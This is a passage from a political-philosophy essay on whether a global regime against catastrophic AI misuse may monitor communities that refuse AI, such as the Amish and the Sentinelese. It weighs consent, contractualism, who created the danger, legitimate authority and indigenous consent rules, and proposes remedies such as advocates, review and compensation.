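Klosko distinguishes the members of a scheme from neighbours who benefit incidentally, as people do when the country next door has law and order, though he leaves open exactly where the line falls. But if India monitored laboratories in Chennai and this happened to protect North Sentinel Island, it would be strange to say that the islanders had joined a scheme and were obliged to contribute their share.

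### Would they agree if they knew the danger?

People who refuse monitoring have not agreed to it, even if they would consent once they understood what could happen. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the standard argument for this, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". For example, a farmer who would have sold a field if someone had made him an offer has not sold it. An official who appeals to hypothetical consent may show only that the regime is good for people.

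Remaining in a monitored world is not consent either. David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in their country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who objects to a worldwide regime has even less choice, because they cannot move to a country outside it.

The philosopher David Estlund has tried to defend the idea that people can be bound by consent they never gave. A promise to become someone's slave is not binding, because it is wrong to make such a promise. Estlund argues that a refusal should likewise have no force when it is wrong to refuse, so people may be bound as if they had agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics answer that the duty may then come directly from whatever made the refusal wrong. If refusing inspection is wrong because it endangers others,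 that danger is already a reason to accept inspection, and the imaginary consent adds no further reason.

Even if hypothetical consent counts for something, more information would not lead every community to agree. A community might accept the official estimate of the danger but refuse monitoring because its members believe that God decides when they die and that strangers must not watch them pray. The official could say that they would agree if they gave up their religion, but he or she would then be predicting what different people would accept.

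In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko proposes an "alternative test" for people who say they do not want an indispensable benefit. They must explain how they would cope without it, since it is easy to reject a benefit that will arrive anyway. A devout pacifist who would rather be conquered than have others fight for him could pass. For such convictions, Klosko asks whether the belief is a matter of "ultimate concern" to the person who holds it, whether or not outsiders find it plausible, a standard the US Supreme Court discussed in a 1965 case on conscientious objectors.

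The religious community would pass this test where only its own protection is at stake. But an army that excuses a pacifist usually loses one soldier, whereas exempting a territory might expose people elsewhere to a risk they have not accepted. The members can give up their own safety but not other people's, and it is doubtful that they can give up their children's.

A second community refuses because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. Klosko is much less sympathetic to people who reject the facts. He argues that someone who denies human-caused climate change still has the duties that follow from it, because the denial is unreasonable and may have taken hold partly out of convenience. He compares such people to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes she cannot reach are sour.

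Doubts about catastrophic AI misuse should be treated differently from doubts about climate change, because the evidence on climate change is overwhelming, whereas estimates of the risk from AI misuse rest largely on guesses. A community could reasonably doubt that exempting it would add a 0.4% chance of catastrophe each year, though it would be less reasonable to insist that the added chance was zero.

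Supporters of the regime also often believe what suits them. A company that sells AI models has an interest in believing that its products are safe as long as someone monitors everyone's property. Klosko accepts that people who run a scheme are as prone to this bias as people who resist it.

The answer to a hypothetical question also depends on the options offered. If an official asked an Amish family to choose between a sensor in the kitchen and a pandemic that kills a billion people, the family might take the sensor. But a fully informed family would also know about DNA screening and human inspectors, and that companies could stop publishing dangerous models. The family would be unlikely to choose the sensor if it were offered those options too.

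### What nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. His contractualism does not depend on guessing what particular people would say.

Under this test, as Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, each person may complain only about what a principle would do to someone in their own position, so different people's complaints cannot be added together. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's complaint would be that he dies, and each of the others could complain only of slight discomfort, so killing him is wrong no matter how many people it would spare.

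The complaints come from general standpoints, such as that of anyone who wants to worship in private, so people who aren't Amish can understand them. The philosopher Rahul Kumar adds that people can object to what a rule permits as well as to its results. For example, a mother could object to a camera above her table even if nobody ever looked at the recording.

For the four main kinds of regime, the complaints compare roughly as follows.

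| Regime | Strongest complaint of someone who refused AI | Strongest complaint of an outsider if that community is left out | Who could reasonably reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Delayed imports, or questions about a factory's electricity | Someone could gather chips there to train a dangerous model | Hardly anyone |
| Occasional inspection | Strangers on the farm; for an isolated people, a fatal infection | A laboratory could operate there for years | Isolated peoples without equipment |
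| Sensors in homes | A lifetime under observation, by technology the family has refused | A resident could prepare an attack indoors | Residents, if lighter checks leave only a small danger |
| AI policing | Injury or detention because of a machine's mistake | Human officers might arrive too late | Residents, unless only machines could act in time |

An Amish farmer and a Sentinelese islander can therefore respond differently to the same inspection rule. The farmer would lose an hour, which is a weak complaint compared with that of someone who might die because nobody inspected a rented barn. The islander could die from a cold caught from the inspector, and the island has no laboratory to find. Scanlon's test would support an exception for the island, even though far more people live elsewhere.

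AI policing should be compared with human policing, not with having no police. An outsider can complain only about the extra danger that would remain if humans did the policing instead. If human officers could reach a farm in an hour and an attack took a month, there would be hardly any extra danger, and the resident's complaint about armed machines would be stronger than the outsider's. If an attack took ten minutes, the outsider would have a much better case.

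### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

The table does not settle how heavily to count a death that will probably never happen. Contractualists disagree about this, and Endörfer illustrates their disagreement with a case borrowed from Kumar. Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, loses an arm to falling aeroplane debris. In the case, ten million people who cannot benefit from air travel live under such paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit in their lifetime.

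Contractualists who judge by prospects would allow the flights, because each person on the ground bears only a tiny risk and the passengers gain a lot. Contractualists who judge by outcomes would have to stop them, because about ten people will be hit, and each victim's complaint of a severe injury outweighs a passenger's complaint of a missed trip.

In a 2015 article, Johann Frick defended judging a policy by the prospects it gives each person. He imagined a million children who will all die of a virus unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if everyone got the second vaccine, but it offers each child the better prospect, and Frick argued that giving it can be justified to each of them.

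People who judge by outcomes reply that some children will certainly die, and that not knowing their names does not weaken their complaints. As Zameska describes this view, it requires weighing an outcome in full whatever its probability, which can lead to paralysis. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Endörfer would count a harm in full only if it is foreseeable, meaning that somebody is almost certain to suffer it.

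The choice between prospects and outcomes matters most for sensors in homes. In the earlier model, exempting 400,000 residents adds a 0.4% annual chance of an attack that kills 1.2 billion of the world's eight billion people. The added risk of death for any one outsider is

0.004 × 0.15 = 0.0006

a year, or about one in 1,700. If death would cost that person 40 years of life, the expected loss is about nine days a year. A resident whose life constant monitoring makes 10% worse loses the equivalent of 36 days a year, or about 28 after subtracting the protection she receives herself.

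If we judge complaints by people's prospects, hers is about three times as strong as any outsider's. If we instead add everyone up, as in the previous section, the same figures favour monitoring by a factor of almost 5,000. So whether we may add up complaints matters far more here than any plausible correction to the 10%.

The result changes if attackers move to the exempt territory. With border checks that stop nine in ten of them, the annual risk of catastrophe is about 8%, and each outsider's expected loss rises to around 176 days a year, which gives outsiders a stronger complaint than the resident's. But the resident can still reasonably reject the sensor as long as the authorities can monitor the newcomers instead.

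When we judge by outcomes, the time span matters. If nobody moves and the annual risk stays at 0.4%, the chance of an attack would take about 750 years to reach 95%, so the attack is hardly foreseeable in Endörfer's sense. If attackers move freely, an attack is close to certain within a few years, and a future victim's death would outweigh any complaint about a camera.

If the regime used armed machines to police 400,000 people for decades, they would very probably kill someone by mistake, and that person's complaint would be as strong as that of someone who died in an attack. Scanlon allows the number of people harmed to decide between equally serious harms, so the machines might still be justified if a catastrophe was nearly certain without them. If a catastrophe was unlikely, deaths caused by the regime would be more foreseeable than the deaths it was meant to prevent.

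Endörfer objects mainly that judging by prospects cannot explain what others owe Jeb after his injury. It supports only compensation discounted by the odds of injury. If losing an arm called for $1 million, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it would call for one dollar, which Endörfer considers callous. A regime that paid every resident a dollar for the risk of wrongful detention would leave an innocent farmer with almost nothing if the police detained him. The regime should compensate him for the harm he actually suffers.

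### Who made the danger?

Jeb never flies, but air travel still puts him at risk for other people's benefit, much as AI puts people who refuse it at risk. A security regime would go further, as if Jeb were also asked to help make flights safe. People who refuse AI can reply that others created the danger and now expect them to help protect against it.

The best argument for communities that refuse AI is that other people created the danger, and it weakens the appeals to benefit, fairness and reasonable agreement. An Amish farmer is better off with effective monitoring than in a world that has dangerous AI and no regime. But if nobody had built the dangerous models, he would have had neither the danger nor the monitoring. Suppose a chemical plant poisons a village's well and then gives the villagers filters. The filters benefit them, but they don't owe the plant any work in return.

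If anyone owes a debt here, it is the people who created the danger. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued in *Reciprocity* (1986) that people should return the benefits they receive and make reparation for the harm they do. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1985 that someone who produces a danger and then sells protection against it is a racketeer, but that a protector who had little control over the danger may be legitimate.

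Tilly's distinction weakens the racketeering argument against some of the people who want a regime. Attackers bear most of the responsibility for an attack. The companies that built the models and the governments that encouraged them share some of it, but a customer who used AI to write emails bears very little. A child in a country with no AI industry bears none, and her parents could ask for protection without being racketeers. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the United States and China, which would run MIRI's regime and produce much of the most capable AI.

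Abstainers may also gain from AI indirectly, through better medicines or richer customers. Simmons would say that they merely receive most of these benefits rather than accept them. But an Amish patient who knowingly asked for a drug designed with AI would have accepted a benefit, and might owe something for it. That debt could justify charging more for the drug, but not putting a camera in the patient's home.

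At the very least, the people who build and use AI should pay for the regime. The 560 human inspectors from the earlier example would cost $56 million a year, or about $2.80 a year for each of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, which cost around $31,000 each in 2025. No Amish district would want ten times as many inspectors, but even that many would cost only $28 a chip each year.

If AI companies helped create the danger that makes monitoring necessary, it is also harder to justify an intrusive method by its low cost. Governments normally weigh privacy against expense, and someone might prefer cameras to inspectors because cameras cost less. But the companies' wish to save money is a weak reason to impose cameras on a family that wants neither. The companies should pay for the least intrusive method that works, even if it costs several times as much.

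Scanlon's test does not clearly require AI builders to stop everything, as some abstainers would say they should, since a patient who would die without an AI-designed drug has a complaint as serious as anyone's. Stopping the most dangerous activities is easier to defend. A company that could no longer publish a model capable of helping people make pathogens would lose money and some customers, and researchers would lose a useful tool. Their complaints would be weaker than that of a family under constant observation. Governments should therefore prohibit such releases before they consider putting sensors in the homes of people who refused AI.

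However, stopping now would not recall the models people have already downloaded, and somebody would still have to enforce the halt against secret training. The danger would continue to threaten people who had done nothing to create it.

The origin of a danger therefore does not determine what people may do about it. If an arsonist sets fire to a forest, firefighters may cut a firebreak through an orchard to save a town, even though its owner had nothing to do with the fire. The arsonist should pay for the trees. The orchard's owner would have a much stronger objection if the firefighters were still lighting fires themselves, and he could rightly demand that they stop. But if they refused, the town would still need the firebreak.

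Anyone could reasonably reject a rule that let people create a danger and pass the burden of containing it to those who took no part, because that would reward carelessness. A rule that requires small sacrifices from bystanders in an emergency, whoever caused it, is much harder to reject. The second rule would cover chip tracking and a search of a rented barn. It would not cover a permanent camera in a home, because that is not a small sacrifice, and AI companies could not demand one while they were still releasing models that added to the danger. The people they endangered might still have a claim to the camera if nothing less intrusive would keep them alive, and the companies would then have wronged both those people and the family being watched.

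## Who may decide for people who never consented

An action can be justified even if the person taking it has no authority, meaning the right to make rules that others should follow because that person made them. If a town needs a firebreak, a neighbour who is right about the wind might be justified in felling an orchard's trees, but he would need authority to tell the rest of the valley what to plant next year. The orchard's owner may accept that the town needs the firebreak and still ask who ordered the cutting.

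*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, defines an institution as legitimate if people have a reason to comply with its rules whatever their content. The paper doesn't require the institution to be perfectly just, because people disagree about justice and would otherwise end up supporting no institution.

Anybody may stop someone from growing a virus in a barn, so authority matters little in that case. It matters much more when an official orders all farmers to register their tenants, because a reasonable farmer may doubt that the register is necessary.

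### Kant's neighbours

Immanuel Kant argued that if you are "unavoidably side by side with others", they may require you to live under a common legal order even if you never agreed to it (quoted in Waldron 1993, *Special Ties and Natural Duties*). His reason was that even good people disagree about their rights, and if each acts on his own judgement, nobody is secure. Ripstein argues in *Authority and Coercion* that without public authority, arbitrary individual force prevails even when everyone acts in good faith.

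Waldron applies this first to near neighbours, whose conflicts are the most frequent and dangerous. In his view, the legal order should then grow as people begin to affect one another over longer distances. Engineered viruses would make almost everyone neighbours in this sense. It is doubtful whether the argument covers the Sentinelese, because the outside world endangers them far more than they endanger it.

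Kant's argument also applies to powerful states. A government that decides by itself that a foreign village is dangerous, and sends drones, is acting on its own judgement in a way he thought people must give up. His reasoning supports a common authority whose courts could rule against the United States and China as well as against the village, but it gives neither country the right to appoint itself as that authority.

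### When an institution may claim obedience

To explain how people can owe support to an institution they never joined, Waldron imagines a father named Hobbes who divides a cake equally among his five children. A neighbour's child, Calvin, watches over the fence and asks for an equal slice, but he is an outsider to this division. People are insiders to an institution if part of its purpose is to do justice to their claims, and insiders have to accept its rulings.

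Outsiders' only duty to a just institution is not to undermine it. French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, killing one person, and French officials then hindered New Zealand's investigation. Waldron thinks hindering the investigation was a separate wrong from the bombing, even though the officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws and probably never benefited from them.

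If an AI regime exists to settle which countries may build what, people who have refused AI are outsiders to it, as Calvin is. They should not hide a chip smuggler, but they don't have to obey the regime's orders about their own homes. To demand more of them, the regime would have to weigh their privacy, worship and isolation along with everyone else's interests. Waldron adds that outsiders can sometimes justly demand to be treated as insiders.

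He also sets three tests for an institution that claims obedience. It must be just, it must be able to do its job, and there must be a good reason to recognise it instead of a rival.

A. John Simmons objected that nobody can acquire duties this way. He imagined strangers in Montana who set up an institute to help philosophers, run it fairly, and send him a bill. Waldron replies that justice does not require anyone to help philosophers, but that people might have to pay if the institute housed the homeless and no other organisation did so adequately.

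Preventing mass death is more like housing the homeless than like helping philosophers. But Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes, gives a further reply from Simmons, that states drew up the limited principles they now claim the right to administer. A council that defined the AI danger and then named itself the enforcer would face the same objection. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) argues that the distinction between insiders and outsiders fails without a theory of fairness to support it, and fairness is a weak basis for claims on people who refused the technology.

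### Does this favour whoever is strongest?

Waldron's third test seems to favour more powerful organisations. He writes that if one organisation is dominant and unchallenged in a territory, that is usually reason enough to recognise it, and that there may be reason to choose the more powerful of rival organisations. On this reading, the United States and China would qualify to run an AI regime because nobody else could enforce one.

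He answers that power only settles the choice between organisations that are already just, much as a country has to choose one side of the road to drive on. Greater popular support could also settle it. He adds that most people think an institution is just only if those subject to it can settle their disagreements by some form of voting. A council of two governments would fail that requirement, however strong it was compared with a rival.

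This works less well in a real dispute, where the strongest party usually also judges whether it is just. That party can also prevent rivals from forming and then point out that it has none. The choice between cameras and human inspectors matters very much to an Amish family, whereas it hardly matters which side of the road people drive on. The power of the United States and China is a good reason to want both in any regime, but not to let them run it alone.

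### A say for everyone under coercion

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh goes further than Waldron. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he argues that democrats must give foreigners a say in how a country controls its borders, because border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens. Democratic theory requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a political process in which they can take part as free and equal participants.

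Abizadeh argues that the democratic public has no boundary in principle. No vote can settle who belongs to it, he says, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. This is his answer to the objection that democracy needs a fixed people who govern themselves.

Scanlon's test is whether people could reasonably reject a rule, and an enlightened dictator could apply it without consulting anyone. Abizadeh requires people to actually participate in the decision. By his standard, rules written by two governments alone would lack democratic legitimacy even if nobody had a reasonable objection to them.

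Abizadeh bases the claim on coercion because this assumes less than the broader principle that everyone affected should have a say. A country that pays more for phones because of chip controls is affected but not coerced, while one that faces air strikes if it builds a data centre is coerced. *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) also counts surveillance as coercive when officials stand ready to use force against people who break the law, even if the officials' orders are secret.

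David Miller's *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, the main reply to Abizadeh, distinguishes coercion from prevention and argues that prevention need not undermine anyone's autonomy or entitle them to a democratic say. In one of Miller's examples, as Abizadeh recounts it, a Scottish landowner threatens that anyone who lands on his remote island will be shot. Most people never wanted to go there, so the threat barely restricts them, and a ban on building AI would restrict an Amish farmer about as little.

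Abizadeh responds that the law against murder also threatens people who would never kill, yet democrats think those people should have a say in it. If laws that merely forbid things needed no democratic justification, neither would much of the criminal code.

The two philosophers' disagreement hardly matters for the heaviest burdens. Miller's exception covers laws that forbid something, such as building AI, but not laws that compel particular acts, such as wearing a tag or registering a tenant. Even on his view, then, people who refuse AI should have a say in those duties. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes a different limit, under which only people coerced involuntarily and indefinitely can demand democratic legitimation. A permanent worldwide regime would meet both conditions.

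It is less clear how much say people who never consented should have. Abizadeh does not specify which institutions should give them one, but he rules out letting a permanent majority impose laws on a permanent minority without giving that minority reasons. He also accepts that protecting a minority might occasionally justify giving it some control over its own borders.

### Answering before and after the use of force

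Having a say in the rules would not help a community much if another country wanted to send troops tomorrow. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes a procedure for military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent.

A state that wanted to use force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review the action afterwards. That body would judge whether the state had described the threat accurately and used proportionate force. If the state failed either test, it would face penalties. If it passed both, the states that had opposed the action could face penalties instead, such as having to help pay for reconstruction. If the Security Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar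 procedures.

Powerful states might promise compensation and then not pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that these states deposit assets beforehand, an arrangement used in the 1981 agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis. They also want to prevent a permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing the verdict on its own conduct. The Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that a decision would need nine of fifteen votes and no member could veto it.

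Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, describes the main criticisms. David Luban fears that any general rule allowing preventive war would license too many wars, and others object to giving democracies special rights to govern the rest. Banta himself objects that the scheme does too little about the harm that follows such a war, and that its supporters hardly consider how the people they attack will react. Those people would include abstainers if their territory were the target, and the attacker would have to answer to other states but not to the people it had bombed.

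By 2011, Buchanan and Keohane doubted that a democratic coalition would work, since China and Russia would probably see it as a hostile alliance. They now preferred "precommitment", in which a democracy would choose in advance which states could intervene if violence overwhelmed its government, and could revoke the agreement at will.

A state that abstains from AI could adapt this idea by agreeing in advance which neighbours may enter, and on what evidence, if foreigners build a laboratory there that its own police cannot close. The neighbours would then have its consent, but the state could revoke the agreement just as the evidence appeared.

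### What indigenous peoples' consent requires

The most developed rules for asking a community before acting on its land concern indigenous peoples. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2007), not a treaty. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, from 1989, binds the states that ratify it, but only about two dozen have, not including India or the United States.

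The Declaration forbids relocating indigenous peoples or storing hazardous materials on their land without their free, prior and informed consent. It is less strict about other laws and projects that affect them, requiring states to consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" consent before going ahead. Convention 169 likewise requires consultation that aims at agreement, but does not always require the parties to reach it.

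Article 30 of the Declaration comes closest to the case of a security regime. It allows military activities on indigenous land without the people's agreement if a "relevant public interest" justifies them, but the state must consult the people first.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples explains what consent involves in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). Consent is free if nobody intimidates the people and they choose their own representatives. It is prior if consultation begins while the proposal is still taking shape and leaves them time to decide in their own way. It is informed if they receive accurate information, in a language they understand, on matters such as possible harm and whether the project is reversible. The people decide collectively, and their agreement must be reviewed and renewed.

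Communities that consented to an AI regime under threat of air strikes would not be consenting freely. If two governments finished the regime's rules before showing them to anyone else, consultation would come too late.

The Expert Mechanism doesn't answer the sensitive question of whether this amounts to a veto, and thinks that arguments about a veto largely detract from the idea of consent. Under its guidance, a state that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and has to prove that its action is necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. The people should be able to challenge the action before a court or similar body. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada also required a compelling objective and protection for future generations' benefit from the land.

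A refusal therefore creates a strong presumption, but a state can overcome it. Preventing a pandemic would surely be a compelling objective, but a government would find it much harder to prove that it needed a camera in every home if inspectors could instead check the few buildings with laboratory equipment.

Contacting the Sentinelese to ask for their consent could kill them. The Expert Mechanism says that a people can express refusal by deciding to avoid contact, and that states should respect this refusal and protect the people's territory. That rules out anything that involves landing on the island. But the islanders' avoidance of contact doesn't show what they would think of a satellite, so an outsider has to decide. A guardian could speak for them, with a mandate only to defend their isolation and oppose landings, and no power to consent on their behalf. The guardian could still support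 a patrol that kept armed strangers away, since the islanders try to do that themselves.

None of these rules protect the Amish, who are not an indigenous people. The rules are partly a response to a history of colonisation and dispossession that the Amish do not share, but a regime could still use the same procedure.

### A council of two great powers

MIRI's draft treaty would give control to a council of the United States and China that could amend its own rules. One way to judge the council is by Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions, under which an institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must broadly meet its stated goals, and must provide benefits that people could not get without it. It should also supply reliable information, be open enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals.

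They rated the UN Security Council poorly on openness and noted that no court can review its decisions. They still judged it legitimate, partly because peacekeeping works. A council of two could claim a much greater benefit if it prevented a catastrophe, but it would begin with no such record. It would also lack the Security Council's ten elected members, who can at least ask questions in its meetings.

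The council's power to amend its own rules is useful because limits on training would need frequent changes as methods improved, and a conference of 190 states might take years to agree on each one. But Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to revise their terms of accountability through reasoned discussion that includes everyone with a legitimate stake. A council that could lower a computing limit and extend monitoring to private homes by the same procedure would have far too much discretion. The treaty could let the council adjust technical limits on its own but require much wider agreement for any new duty on people or their land.

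Without such changes, the council might be justified in stopping a particular attack, as anyone would be. But it would have no good claim that the rest of the world should obey its standing orders just because it issued them.

### Remedies a regime could grant

According to *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, people can hold power to account only if they have information and some way to impose sanctions. An advisory panel that sees no evidence and cannot stop anything would have neither. The stronger remedies in the table would provide at least one, and most would leave the protection intact.

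| Remedy | What a regime could safely grant | What would endanger the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Seats or advocates | Early access to proposals, a right to speak, and power to demand a review | A veto for each community over the ban on dangerous AI |
| Control over methods | A choice among methods that meet the same standard | A choice of no checks where there is dangerous equipment |
| Independent review | A hearing before entry if time allows, and afterwards if not | A full hearing before every urgent search |
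| Expiry dates | Intrusive powers that lapse unless members renew them | A ban that lapses by default |
| Redress | Compensation from money deposited in advance | Nothing, provided that claims do not delay urgent action |

People who refuse AI would gain little from one vote among 190, so an advocate who could demand a review would be more useful to them than a seat. The Amish have no central government, but since the 1960s a national steering committee has spoken for many of them to American officials. Isolated peoples would need the guardian to speak for them. Taking part could also later be presented as agreement. The Expert Mechanism describes a case in which Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of a decision, although consent had not been obtained. An advocate should therefore be able to put a refusal on record.

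Control over how checks are done would probably matter most in daily life. The regime would set the standard, for example that any working laboratory must be detected within a month, and the community would decide how to meet it. One district might choose human inspectors, and another might police itself under outside audit. If no acceptable method met the standard, the community would have to give up the equipment that made checks necessary.

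Independent review takes time, which attackers could use. A hearing that lasts D has to fit, along with the interval between checks (C) and the time needed to intervene (R), into the time an attacker needs (A):

C + R + D < A.

If an attack takes three years to prepare, checks are yearly and intervention takes a month, the hearing could last almost two years. If an attack takes days, the review has to come after the intervention. Secret intelligence is another obstacle. In some security cases, Britain uses "special advocates", lawyers who may see the secret evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. This safeguard is imperfect, but much better than letting the accuser review itself.

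Putting an expiry date on the whole regime is dangerous. If members had to renew it every five years and each vote had a 95% chance of passing, ten renewals in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The ban on dangerous AI should therefore continue until members repeal it. Powers to enter homes or install sensors could safely expire if lighter checks remained, and officials would then have to show regularly that they still needed these powers.

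Redress weakens protection least because it does not limit what inspectors can find. At the rate given earlier, one screening of an Amish population would produce 400 false alarms, and paying $10,000 for each would cost $4 million. Money could not undo the harm from an infection brought to North Sentinel Island, so the guardian's power to refuse landings matters more there.

The great powers would probably resist independent review of their own strikes most of all. Banta reports that Buchanan hopes they would accept it because they need credibility and allies, and suggests that this hope may seem farcical. But a review held after a strike could not delay that strike, so neither power could refuse by arguing that the review would let an attacker escape.
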